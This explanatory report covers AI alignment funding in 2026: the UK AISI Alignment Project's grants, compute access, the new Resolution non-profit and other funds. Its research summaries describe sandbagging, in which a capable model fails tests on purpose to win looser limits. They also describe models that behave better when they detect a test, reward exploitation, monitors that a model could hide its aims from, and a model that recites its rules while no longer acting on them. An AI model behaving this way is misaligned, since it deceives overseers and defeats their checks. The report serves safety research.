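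They applied the theory to sandbagging, in which a system deliberately does badly on a test. A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the result depends on which systems are biased. A company lets an AI system choose the size of an order between 0 and 1, and the right size is equally likely to be any number in that range. The system always aims too high by a fixed amount *b*, its bias, and the company's loss is the square of the error. The company can cap the order size, and if it knows the bias, the best cap is 1 − *b*. A lower cap blocks too many large orders that would have been right, and a higher one allows too much over-ordering.

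Now suppose the system is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only a strong one can pass a certain test.

- **The strong system has the smaller bias.** Its bias is 0.1 and the weak one's is 0.3, so the company wants caps of 0.9 and 0.7. The strong system passes the test because it wants the higher cap. The weak one would like that cap too, but it cannot pass. The company does as well as if it had known which system it had.
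- **The strong system has the larger bias.** The company now wants to cap the strong system at 0.7 and the weak one at 0.9. The strong system fails the test on purpose and gets 0.9. The company can do no better than to set one cap for both, at about 0.78, and the test is useless.

Bergemann and colleagues proved a general version of this for cases where ability and bias rise or fall together. The result matters because AI companies already use test results to decide how much freedom to give a model. Whether that works depends on whether more capable models are better or worse aligned, and economic theory cannot determine which is true.

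A second application concerns a training method that produces a biased system when nobody knows exactly how large the bias will be. Bergemann and colleagues use "interpretability" for how precisely the designer can predict the bias, a narrower meaning than the usual one. They found that alignment and interpretability can replace each other when the designer decides how tightly to restrict the system, but that each is worth more when the other is good. The same order-size example gives these results:

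| Bias that the training method produces | Best cap | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.0087 |
| 0 or 0.2, equally likely | 0.86 | 0.0154 |
| Always 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.0540 |
| 0.2 or 0.4, equally likely | 0.68 | 0.0549 |

Removing the uncertainty saves about 0.007 when the average bias is 0.1, but only about 0.001 when it is 0.3. If the system is badly biased, the company has to cap it tightly anyway, so knowing the exact bias changes little. On this account, progress on either alignment or interpretability raises the return on the other, so a funder should not treat them as rival causes.

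The most hopeful result is about a weak AI monitor that supervises a strong system. The monitor can't identify the right action and may be biased. Bergemann and colleagues showed that a designer who doesn't know the monitor's bias can still offer it a menu of reward schemes such that it always picks one that makes the strong system do what the human wants.

But the monitor has to be able to see the strong system's bias, for example by reading its written reasoning. The theorem doesn't cover a system that can hide its aims from the monitor. Another of their results, in which agents report on one another, requires rewards that are free and unlimited. In training, rewards are just numbers that can be raised freely. It is less clear that a finished system would still pursue rewards, or that a larger reward would outweigh its other learned goals.

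Bergemann and colleagues describe their examples as "deliberately stylized" and hope others will follow up with experiments. They also leave part of the original project for later. AISI's description of the grant includes "memory design", the study of what an AI system should remember or forget, but memory is not among the paper's five applications.

### Silverstein and Ganguli on predictable training

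Models that fit their training data equally well can behave differently on new inputs. This is partly because of the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its errors. Modern optimisers work well, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions they will find.

Optimisation is often pictured as a ball rolling across a landscape in which height represents error. Ordinary optimisers behave as if there were friction, so the ball slows and settles in a valley that depends on where it started and on many small details. Silverstein and Ganguli are working on Energy Conserving Descent, a method Silverstein developed with G. Bruno De Luca. It removes the friction, so the ball keeps its energy and does not simply stop in the first valley it meets. If the ball's motion is irregular enough, physicists can calculate the probability of finding it in each part of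 the landscape, much as they can for molecules in a gas without tracking each one.

Knowing the distribution is useful only if the ball is likely to end up in the right places. Suppose the time the ball spends in a valley is proportional to the valley's volume. A valley that is 10% wider than another in each of 100 directions has nearly 14,000 times the volume, and real models have billions of directions. If the larger valley contains a simple but misaligned solution, the ball will almost certainly be there, and the researchers' very accurate prediction of this failure would not prevent it.

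They therefore plan to test whether predictability also lets them steer training towards "more complex, aligned solutions" instead of simpler, misaligned ones. They will also test whether a change to a transformer's attention blocks, the parts of a language model that relate words to one another, speeds up training. Even if the steering works, it will require a way to recognise an aligned solution, a hard problem that is left to others.

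### A test of alignment midtraining

The project has also supported experiments on a method that AI developers might use soon. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) acknowledge support from the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Most of the team works at the non-profit Arcadia Impact.

Developers cannot show a model the right behaviour for every situation it will meet. In midtraining, which follows initial training on general text, they train the model on many documents about how it should behave and why. They hope the model will learn the principles and apply them in situations that the later, more specific training doesn't cover.

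Baines and colleagues tested this with an invented job. A model has to choose one of five trading ships for a route. It can follow a charter with seven rules, or it can pick the cheapest ship to maximise profit. The experiment has four steps:

1. Train the model on documents that describe dispatchers who follow one of the two motives.
2. Teach it to follow instructions, as with an ordinary chatbot.
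3. Give it 8,192 examples of the job in which the charter and profit lead to the same choice.
4. Test it on cases in which they lead to different choices.

The examples in the third step reveal nothing about which motive is right, so any preference in the fourth must come from somewhere else. In the basic version, midtraining worked very well. Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with cases that favoured the opposite motive. These are the results for GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model they used, after midtraining on 190 million tokens (the fragments of words that a model processes):

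| Motive in midtraining | Final examples | Choices that followed the midtraining motive |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | All ambiguous | 90% |
| Charter | 2% favoured profit | 13% |
| Profit | All ambiguous | 92% |
| Profit | 2% favoured the charter | 46% |

The conflicting examples totalled fewer than 100,000 tokens, about one for every 2,000 tokens of midtraining material. One possible explanation for the result is that "maximise profit" fits all 8,192 final examples, while "follow the charter" fails on 164. The ambiguous examples cannot offset those failures because they fit both rules equally well. A developer who relied on midtraining would therefore need final training data with almost no conflicting examples, which would be hard to produce for a general-purpose model.

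Asking the model would not reveal the problem. After the 2% change, the charter-trained model still recited the rules correctly, and its answers still favoured them over profit at about the same rate as before. Only its choices had changed. They had also become more sensitive to price, with the model picking charter-compliant ships less often as their cost rose.

In another experiment, Baines and colleagues used final examples that demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules, then tested whether models followed the other two. GLM-4.5-Air complied with those two 19% of the time without midtraining on the charter and 53% of the time with it. Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model, improved less, from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank when the midtraining documents described the two rules without showing any model following them. This makes midtraining less promising for its most ambitious use, which is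 to teach behaviour that nobody can demonstrate.

The final training method also mattered. With another Gemma model, midtraining raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when the final stage used worked examples, but by only eight points when it used reinforcement learning without written reasoning. In a version with written reasoning, the model sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest ship.

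These results are from small, artificial settings. The final task was narrow, the instruction training used only a tenth of the data in the public recipe it was based on, and the models did not go through the full process a company uses before release. Baines and colleagues also found that midtraining helps when later training covers all the rules, so they do not argue that developers should abandon it. They concluded that there is not enough public evidence to say it can solve the central difficulties of aligning powerful AI.

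The paper is some evidence against the worry that company money would keep the fund's researchers away from awkward subjects. The charter resembles the written principles that developers use to train current models, and the fund supported work showing how easily such principles can lose their effect, even though four AI companies are among its backers. However, Baines and colleagues could not test the companies' own versions of the method, because the companies do not publish enough detail about them.

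## Compute and model access for the funded researchers

The midtraining experiments were possible because GLM-4.5-Air and Gemma are open-weight models. Their developers published the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so anyone with enough computing power can download the models, retrain them and study their internal workings. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models private, but outsiders can send those models text and read the replies.

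The Alignment Project offered its researchers a good deal of computing power, but no funder has announced giving them closer access to a private model than ordinary paying customers get.

### What researchers could ask for

The largest known item is up to £5 million in AWS credits. In its guidance to applicants, the UK AI Security Institute offered credits for "training, experimentation, and scaling" and said it would arrange each project's support case by case. AWS expected researchers to use the credits for control experiments and stress-testing model safety. Applicants could also request dedicated hardware if they needed it for security or safety.

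The UK AI Security Institute counted access to computing resources as an eligible cost, so applicants could budget for a cloud provider other than AWS or for a subscription to a company's model.

The UK government's website for the project also mentions "API credits". An API lets a researcher's program send text to a company's model and get a reply, usually for a fee per token. The website does not name the companies whose models these credits cover. AWS sells access to other developers' models, including Anthropic's, so the API credits may be part of the AWS offer.

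In August 2025 AISI told applicants that it would explain later how it would allocate the AWS credits. It has published no such explanation, and no figure for how much of the £5 million researchers have used.

Researchers could also get advice. AISI expected a typical project to include monthly calls with its research sponsor, and Davidson reported that AISI's alignment and control teams would both help. An hour with someone who knows which experiments tend to fail could save an economist or physicist new to AI a lot of computing time.

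### What the AI companies supplied

Anthropic and Microsoft, two of the four AI companies among the backers, have not published the size of their contributions. Transformer reported that Anthropic would provide computing alongside AWS, and City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* reports the same. Both articles covered the launch and may rely on the same briefing, so City AM's article only weakly confirms Transformer's.

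When OpenAI announced its grant, it treated research on frontier models as mainly a job for AI companies and did not mention giving grantees access to its own models.

The project's public documents do not offer access to a private model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) or checkpoints (copies saved at intervals during training), or to models that a company has not yet released. Researchers might have wanted these, and customers cannot buy them. A grantee could have a private agreement with a company, but nobody has announced one.

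### AISI's own access

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has better access to models and compute than the researchers it funds. It tells job applicants that its staff have "priority access to top models" and substantial computing resources, and it has signed a new research agreement with Google DeepMind.

Its access has limits too. City AM reported at the launch that AISI's tests of models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had suffered because it could not directly examine their weights or training data. The companies cooperate voluntarily, so they decide how much AISI sees. AISI's Model Transparency team does some of its own research on open-weight models, according to the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

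No published rule allows a research sponsor to share AISI's model access with a grantee. A sponsor who has tested newer models might still steer a project away from a problem those models no longer have, as far as AISI's agreements with the companies allow.

### What each level of access allows

Some alignment questions need no model at all, while others need records that only a developer has.

| What a researcher has | What it allows | Example |
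|---|---|---|
| No model | Proofs and the design of rules | Bergemann and Morris's work on incentives |
| An interface to a private model | Comparing its behaviour in different situations | Testing whether a monitor notices when a model sabotages a program |
| Downloadable weights | Reading activations and retraining the model | The midtraining experiments |
| Weights, training data and training code | Repeating the training with one change | Testing whether removing certain documents prevents a bad habit |
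| A company's checkpoints or unreleased models | Tracing how a frontier model changed, or studying it before release | None announced |

The ELLIS Institute's question, whether a model can tell that someone is testing it, shows how much the level of access matters. Through an interface, a researcher can give the model an obviously artificial task and a realistic version of it. If the model behaves better in the artificial one, it may have recognised the test. If it behaves equally well in both, the researcher can't tell whether it is reliable or recognised both as tests.

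With the weights, the researcher can record the model's activations during both tasks and look for a pattern that appears only when the model seems to detect a test. They can then suppress the pattern and run the tasks again. If the model starts misbehaving, its good behaviour probably depended on detecting the test. With checkpoints and training data as well, they could find out when the pattern first appeared and which data produced it.

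Retraining an open model also lets researchers cause a failure deliberately and study it. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that releases open-weight models, offers up to $50,000 in credits for such work on its training service. Its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) lists several questions close to AISI's agenda, including when training on a narrow harmful task makes a model behave badly in general, whether early signs show that a model will learn to exploit its reward, and whether safety training can survive later attempts to remove it. To study these questions, researchers have to change the model and compare it with the original, so an interface that only returns answers is of little use.

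Researchers who study training need more than a model's weights. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for its training data, so researchers cannot repeat the process that made those models. Some developers release more, such as a Swiss public consortium that published its model's weights, data and training code. Otherwise, researchers have to train their own models, as Silverstein and Ganguli must to test their optimiser "at meaningful scale", as the UK AI Security Institute describes the plan.

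### How far £5 million goes

At about $1.33 to the pound, £5 million is $6.65 million. An equal share for each of the 60 projects would be about $111,000.

AI companies now use a lot of AI to do their own research. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company gave a median of $2,400 of AI per researcher per day at list prices. At that rate the credits would last:

$6,650,000 ÷ $2,400 ≈ 2,800 researcher-days

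That is about 11 years of work for one person at 250 days a year, or 46 working days for each project. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's heaviest users get through about $23,000 a day. At that rate, one person would use up a project's share in less than a week.

The comparison is rough. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* values researchers' use of AI agents at the prices customers pay, which overstate what the AI costs OpenAI to run. But the figure leaves out the chips that run the researchers' experiments. It is also from late 2026, more than a year after AWS offered the credits, and the sums are rising fast. If the doubling continued for one more month, the 11 years would shrink to five and a half.

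The same credits look more generous when a researcher spends them on experiments. AISI has published the cost of running a model through 100 million tokens of a simulated cyberattack, a long and demanding test. The table uses those figures and an assumed price of $4 per hour for one GPU, the type of chip that trains and runs AI models. Actual GPU prices vary with the chip and the contract.

| Use of the credits | Unit price | All £5m buys | One project's share buys |
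|---|---|---|---|
| A day of AI at OpenAI's median | $2,400 | 2,800 | 46 |
| An hour on one GPU | $4 (assumed) | 1.7 million | 28,000 |
| A 100-million-token test of Claude Opus 4.6 | $85 | 78,000 | 1,300 |
| The same test of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model | $46 | 145,000 | 2,400 |
| The same test of DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model | $1.19 | 5.6 million | 93,000 |

Few alignment projects need 1,300 tests of that length, so the credits are ample for work done through an interface. The 28,000 GPU-hours would run an eight-GPU server continuously for nearly five months.

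Whether that is enough for training depends on what a researcher wants to train. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Take a model that uses 12 billion parameters at a time, on GPUs that each manage 400 trillion operations a second. Midtraining on 190 million tokens, the amount in the experiments on trading ships, would take:

6 × 12 billion × 190 million ÷ 400 trillion ≈ 34,000 seconds

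That is less than ten GPU-hours, or about $40. Real experiments cost many times more, because large models use chips less efficiently and researchers have to run dozens of variations, but a project's share would still cover many of them. Training the same model from scratch on 20 trillion tokens would take about a million GPU-hours and cost $4 million, 60% of all the credits. The coalition could therefore afford thousands of modifications to existing models but only one new model of this size, and frontier models are larger.

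### Does theory need much computing?

Limited compute may not matter much to a fund that supports so much theory. Bergemann and Morris, for example, proved their theorems without needing a data centre. If only 20 of the 60 projects wanted credits, each could receive about $330,000, enough to run an eight-GPU server for 14 months.

That was a strong reply in July 2025, but it is weaker now because, as Irving noted, AI systems can do much of the mathematical work. A theorist who used AI as heavily as the median OpenAI researcher would use up an equal share of the credits in about two months. Mathematicians may need less, since they don't have to write and monitor large amounts of code. Still, a fund that wants fast progress in theory should probably budget for AI as well as salaries.

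### Open-weight models as a substitute

Open-weight models are the obvious alternative to special access for experiments, and they have some advantages over private models. Researchers can run them on their own machines, and no company can change or withdraw a model halfway through a study. Other teams can later repeat the experiment on exactly the same model.

Open-weight models are not years behind private ones, a gap that would make them a poor substitute. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available private model had first reached each open model's score on a general index of ability. The US government's CAISI compared one open model with earlier American ones. AISI measured skill at cyberattacks, as did Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mozilla compared the length of the tasks that models could complete.

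| Comparison | Open-weight model | Time behind the best private models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, December 2026 (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the overall leader | 93 days |
| General ability, December 2026 (Raschka) | Amazon Ergo, the US leader | 177 days |
| General ability, July 2026 (CAISI) | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Cyberattacks, 2026 (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| Cyberattacks (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
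| Length of tasks, September 2026 (Mozilla) | Open models in general | About 4.4 months |

A lag of three to seven months is short by the standards of research funding. The Alignment Project took more than five months after its application deadline to announce its grants. The lag in AISI's tests had also narrowed, from 6–10 months for most of 2025. A researcher loses little by studying Kimi instead of Claude if the failure is one that many models share, such as learning to exploit a reward.

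The lag matters more if a failure appears only above a certain level of ability. Raschka puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 368 on the index and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 337. If models began to hide their abilities convincingly at 350, Claude might do so while Kimi could not. Outsiders would then have to study the problem through an interface, where it is hardest to detect. By the time an open model reached 350, the companies might have released a stronger one. They may also have stronger unreleased models, so the true gap could be wider than any of these figures.

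Free weights can also be expensive to use. Amazon Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, which take up 1.1 terabytes at one byte each. A server with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, so a researcher would need two such servers just to load the model, and more to retrain it. A project's share of the credits would pay for two servers for about ten weeks. Many researchers will instead use smaller models, which are further behind.

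Two models with the same score may also have been trained very differently. If a researcher wants to know whether Anthropic's method of teaching Claude its principles survives later training, an experiment on Kimi can only suggest an answer. Baines and colleagues ran into this limit when they could not reproduce the companies' versions of midtraining, and more AWS credits would not have helped. Anthropic or OpenAI could have helped without sharing any weights, by running the researchers' test on its own checkpoints and returning the results.

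## The missing second round and the new money of 2026

When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced the Alignment Project's first 60 grants in February 2026, it said applications for the next round would open "this summer". Cummings (2026) repeated this to prospective applicants in March, in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects*. No call opened, and by mid-August the UK government had posted on the project's website that AISI was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to run other academic grant programmes.

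AISI has not published a reason for the change, and by early December it had not announced a new date.

### What the notice leaves open

The notice covers only 2026, so a second round could still open in 2027. According to the website, the funders may also consider projects above the current £1 million limit. But the other academic grants may be purely British, like AISI's two earlier schemes, and they may not be about alignment.

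The first round took just over six months from launch to announcement. At that pace, a call that opened in January 2027 would produce grants in about July, almost two years after the first applicants sent in their ideas. The gap also affects grantees. A six-month project that began in March 2026 would have ended around September, with no second call to fund further work.

A lack of money may be part of the reason there has been no second round. According to the website, the first round awarded the whole £27 million, so another would need new contributions. AISI's own planned budget also fell in April 2026.

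AISI's researchers may also have been short of time. In the first round they had to sift all the applications and help the shortlisted teams. By the summer of 2026 they also had 60 projects to advise, and a monthly call with each would mean about three calls every working day. The alignment team, which ran the first round, was losing people at the same time, but no source links those departures to the missing round, and AISI may have had other reasons for not holding one.

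### Irving leaves AISI

Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, announced in May 2026 that he was leaving. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), he gave family reasons for moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area and called AISI his favourite job to date. He planned to start a non-profit for alignment research and keep advising AISI, and he encouraged experienced researchers to apply for his job. He did not mention a second round of grants.

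By then, alignment took up only about a fifth of his time. He spent the rest advising most of AISI's other research teams, so his departure was a loss to them as well as to the grant programme.

Irving had also changed his mind about where safety research belongs. When he left Google DeepMind for AISI, he thought most of the technical work he cared about was best done inside an AI company. He now calls this "a bad take". He still thinks companies are the easiest place for work that needs full access to the most advanced models, but believes their staff come to see this work as the only kind that matters.

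In June, he and six others launched the non-profit under the name Sequent. Two of them, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, came from AISI's alignment team. The other four came from Timaeus, a research group that applies singular learning theory (the mathematics behind the local learning coefficient) to alignment. One of them, Daniel Murfet, had given up a tenured post in mathematics to work there. More researchers from both groups were to join, but the founders did not say how many.

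The founders dropped the name after two weeks because they discovered that a friend and former colleague had launched a software verification company called Sequent about a month before them. They chose the name Resolution instead, after a method of generating proofs in logic.

AISI still has an alignment team. In October 2026, it was advertising for someone to lead the team's work on "Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations" and inviting interest in a research director post. The first title sounds closer to the risks of current AI agents than to the complexity theory in the 2025 agenda, though one job title is weak evidence of a change in direction.

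### Resolution's research plan

Before anyone trains a superintelligent system, Resolution wants to find good reasons to expect that it will be aligned. In its launch announcement, Resolution called most AI companies' approaches "essentially reactive". The methods work, but the companies cannot say when the methods will fail. This becomes a serious problem when a system moves from tests its developers control to long tasks in the outside world.

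One possible source of confidence is a better science of how neural networks learn. If researchers understood training well enough, they could rule out some kinds of misaligned system just by looking at the data and the training method.

The other is an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that the chance of unsafe behaviour falls to a tolerable level as long as something else, such as the amount of training data, is large enough. Suppose someone proved that after *n* training examples the chance of an unsafe action was at most 1/√*n*. A developer would need a million examples to guarantee a chance of at most one in 1,000, and a trillion to guarantee one in a million. A guarantee can therefore be correct but useless if "large enough" is more than anyone can reach in practice.

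Theorists have proved guarantees like this for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution does not expect to prove them for neural networks either. It plans to prove guarantees under certain assumptions about training, then run experiments to make real training match those assumptions as closely as possible. The theorems may never strictly apply to a real model.

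Three of Resolution's areas of interest (scalable oversight, learning theory and game theory) were also in AISI's agenda for the Alignment Project. Resolution adds "heuristic arguments" and the study of "personas". Heuristic arguments are meant to use an understanding of a model's internal mechanisms to estimate how it will behave, including how often it will fail in very rare cases. The study of personas is research meant to find simple patterns underlying a model's varied behaviour.

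Resolution does not think any one of these approaches is likely to succeed, and it accepts that all of them could fail. A portfolio helps most when its projects fail for different reasons. Five projects that each have a 10% chance of success have a 41% chance of at least one success if they are independent. But Resolution's projects all depend partly on automation. Suppose automation has a 50% chance of working, and each project has a 20% chance of success if automation works and none if it doesn't. Each project still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success falls to 34%.

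### Automating the research

Resolution expects most of its impact to come from having AI systems do a large part of the work. This seemed realistic because AI coding agents had improved rapidly since late 2025, which made automated experiments feasible, and AI models had begun to make progress in research mathematics. Resolution gives the example of Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which an AI system had recently disproved.

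Much of the early work will be mundane, such as writing instructions for coding agents and using one company's model to check the work of another's. People will still choose most of the questions, because Resolution thinks current models are worse than the best researchers at judging which theorems and experiments are worthwhile.

Theory is useful here because it gives researchers a second way to catch mistakes. Suppose AI agents produce 1,000 results, of which 50 are right, and all the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones pass experimental tests. That leaves 50 right results and 95 wrong ones, so about a third are right. If researchers then check these against theory, and all the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones pass again, only about ten wrong results remain and 84% of the remaining results are right.

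The calculation works only if theory and experiment miss different mistakes. If the agents misunderstand the problem, an experiment and a proof based on that misunderstanding may both support the wrong answer. Resolution acknowledges that such errors of judgement can be very hard to catch, and that automation may not work in time even if the AI systems involved are not deliberately deceptive.

### Why Resolution wants to be large

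Resolution aims to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Many will work together in Berkeley, California, and others remotely from places such as London and Melbourne.

Its main argument for putting the research areas in one organisation is that they need one another. Debate, for example, is no use if ordinary training never reaches the safe strategies the theory describes, and learning theory might show whether training will reach them. If superintelligence is three years away, separate groups that exchange ideas every six months will do so only six times, while colleagues who talk every week will do so about 150 times.

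Security also costs less per person in a larger organisation. AI companies may refuse to share their most advanced models with an organisation that cannot protect them, and in some cases may not be free to decide alone who gets access. If adequate protection costs $4 million a year, a group of eight pays $500,000 per person, while a group of 80 pays $50,000. A large organisation can also afford the engineers it needs to automate research, and it expects to raise money more easily than several small ones would.

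Resolution recognises that small groups have advantages too, including focus and a distinct culture. It plans to give a handful of research directors considerable freedom over what their teams study and whom they hire, though the directors will all report to Irving.

The founders could have joined an AI company, which would have given them easier access to models. They stayed independent partly because they thought safety teams in companies had settled on too few approaches. They also wanted to be free to speak out if their research showed that alignment was harder than companies hoped ("We might need to yell"). Clark welcomed this independence in *Import AI 461*, even though he co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies they might need to speak out against.

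Resolution's growth could hurt other groups. Resolution acknowledges that experienced researchers are scarce and that it may be competing with other groups for them. If it hires 60 researchers and 40 of them would otherwise have worked on alignment elsewhere, it adds only 20 people to the field, plus whatever the other 40 gain from working together. It also does not plan to take on early-career researchers who need a lot of mentoring. The Alignment Project's and Canada's university grants can pay for them.

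Resolution will publish openly by default, after checking whether a result could be misused. It also hopes to share its automation tools with other non-profits, but doesn't yet know whether the security conditions attached to the most advanced models will allow this.

### The $160 million grant

At its launch, Resolution hoped to raise $100–150 million. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, awarded it $160 million. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is the base grant, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the organisation needs.

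Unlike a promise to pay only if other funders pay too, this condition gives other funders no reason to contribute, because Resolution can satisfy it by recruiting well. Coefficient Giving is the only funder for now, though Resolution hopes to raise larger sums from several sources once it has shown results.

The grant will pay for salaries well above those at universities and other non-profits, for the use of AI models, and for small and medium-sized experiments. Resolution does not plan any large training runs. It will use a small, unspecified part of the base grant to fund other alignment researchers and shared resources for the field.

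Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. The Alignment Project's first round took much longer, but it had to compare hundreds of proposals rather than decide on one.

Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes this as the foundation's largest AI safety grant ever. The foundation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. Its grantmakers had also recommended over $70 million across two years for Redwood Research, the non-profit run by the Alignment Project adviser Buck Shlegeris. Twelve days after first talking to the foundation, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman received an initial $10 million to help set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

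Only part of the $1 billion is for alignment, but that part has grown. Transformer estimated that $12 million went to technical alignment and oversight in 2024, about 7% of that year's total. The Resolution grant alone is up to 16% of $1 billion.

Coefficient Giving made these changes because it thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years. It is also preparing for new donors. According to Resolution, much of the new money may come from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic goes public. If so, independent alignment research may depend heavily on wealth from the companies it studies.

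### Britain's October package

On 24 October 2026, HM Treasury announced an additional £120 million for AISI to spend on research, testing new AI systems and developing technical standards. The Treasury did not mention alignment or grants to outside researchers, and did not say over what period AISI would receive the money. If AISI gets it in equal parts over three years, its annual budget will rise from £60 million to £100 million.

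AISI could still spend some of this on grants, since "research" is a broad term and it has funded grants from its own budget before. But the government has given it a lot of other work. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered AISI's expertise to other countries and to AI companies that want independent tests of their models. AISI must also publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

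Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree on four principles, the first being that "AI does what we want" and that people can step in when it goes wrong. That is very close to the definition of alignment, but the announcement contains no new money for outside research on how to achieve it. It mentions £500 million from the Budget for testing frontier AI, cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. This probably includes AISI's £120 million, so adding the two figures would probably count that money twice.

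Such research was still needed. The Straits Times quoted AISI's warning to Burnham that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though AISI said it was highly uncertain about this.

The October package also included £165 million for biosecurity. Of this, £65 million is for monitoring biological threats and developing treatments and other countermeasures. The other £100 million is for the AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. The lab will have the credits of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, and it will partner with Google DeepMind and the London company Basecamp Research.

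OpenAI and Anthropic also back the Alignment Project, but the largest in-kind contribution any company has disclosed there is AWS's £5 million in cloud credits. The Biosecurity Lab could receive 40 times as much, if valued at list prices. Companies are evidently willing to offer a government laboratory extensive access to their models. They may find this easier for biosecurity than for alignment, because the laboratory will use the models as tools, whereas alignment researchers look for faults in them.

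The government may announce more money for research. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) promised details "in the coming months" of support for AI verification, which checks companies' claims about how they built and tested their systems. Verification would help outsiders confirm that a company had followed an alignment method, but it would not develop new methods.

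### A joint call on groups of AI agents

On 11 June 2026, Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and ARIA, the British public research agency, announced a new joint fund of up to $10 million for research on how large numbers of AI agents behave together. Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, also supports the fund. Schmidt Sciences and ARIA were founding members of the Alignment Project's coalition, which Google DeepMind has not joined. ARIA's involvement means the fund combines government and private money, but the announcement does not give each funder's share.

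The subject overlaps with alignment but is not quite the same. Suppose two shops each use an AI agent to set prices and tell it to maximise profit. If both agents learn that they earn more by keeping prices high together, each does what its owner wants, but customers pay too much. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* argues that work on aligning individual models is therefore not enough.

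Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) lists four research priorities: building realistic test environments such as virtual marketplaces, studying how networks of agents fail, testing the systems that agents use to prove their identity and make commitments, and overseeing and controlling large groups of agents already in use. The last is the closest to the Alignment Project's work.

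Applicants had until 8 August to request either up to $300,000 or between $300,000 and $1 million for projects lasting one to two years. The fund could support ten projects at $1 million each, or 33 at $300,000 each. The funders planned to tell applicants the results in the autumn.

This is coordinated funding, like the Alignment Project. Schmidt Sciences runs the call, but different funders back different projects and can add their own terms. Schmidt Sciences, for example, caps overheads at 10% on the projects it funds. It funds large projects one year at a time and reviews progress before deciding whether to fund the next year. This is easier on a small non-profit than the British government's practice of paying only after each month's work, although funding for later years is less certain.

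The Cooperative AI Foundation lists one selection criterion that directly addresses additionality. Reviewers ask whether some failure of markets, incentives or coordination makes companies unlikely to solve the problem themselves. The criterion should exclude work that a company would do anyway for profit, but not work that another charity or government would have funded.

The Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic Ventures issued another joint call, offering about $10 million, with a deadline of 23 October. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* covers how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe. The call does not count as joint funding here because both funders are private and its subject is not alignment.

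### The sums compared

At about $1.33 to the pound, the main sums of 2026 compare with the Alignment Project as follows:

| Money | Funder | Sum in pounds | Multiple of £27m | Available to outside alignment researchers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, first round | The coalition | Over £27m | 1 | Yes, but the call has closed |
| Resolution, base grant | Coefficient Giving | £81m | 3.0 | A small part |
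| Resolution, conditional grant | Coefficient Giving | Up to £39m | 1.4 | None announced |
| Redwood Research, over two years | Coefficient Giving | Over £53m | 1.9 | None announced |
| Tsimerman's institute, initial grant | Coefficient Giving | £7.5m | 0.3 | None announced |
| Extra money for AISI | UK | £120m | 4.4 | None announced |
| AI Biosecurity Lab, public money | UK | £100m | 3.7 | No |
| AI Biosecurity Lab, credits | OpenAI and Anthropic | Up to £200m | 7.4 | No |
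| Call on groups of AI agents | Google DeepMind, ARIA and others | Up to £7.5m | 0.3 | Partly, but the call has closed |

These sums cover different periods, and the value of the credits depends on the companies' own prices. Still, the full Resolution grant, at £120 million, is more than four times what the whole coalition raised for 60 projects, and almost exactly equal to AISI's extra money from the Treasury.

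Safety research therefore had much more money in 2026 than in 2025, but little of the new money went into joint calls. The only new joint call in the table offers at most 28% of the Alignment Project's total, and only some of that is for work close to alignment. An economist or complexity theorist with a new idea could still approach Coefficient Giving directly or look for a job at Resolution. But no second international call had opened for people who wanted to stay at their universities and try alignment research for the first time, as many of the Alignment Project's intended applicants did.

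## Arguments for and against pooling only grants

The Alignment Project has run only one round, which is not enough to show whether its funders should have built a joint laboratory instead. Evaluators have studied some longer-running joint funding schemes in other fields, so parts of the argument can be checked against those schemes.

### Starting without a treaty

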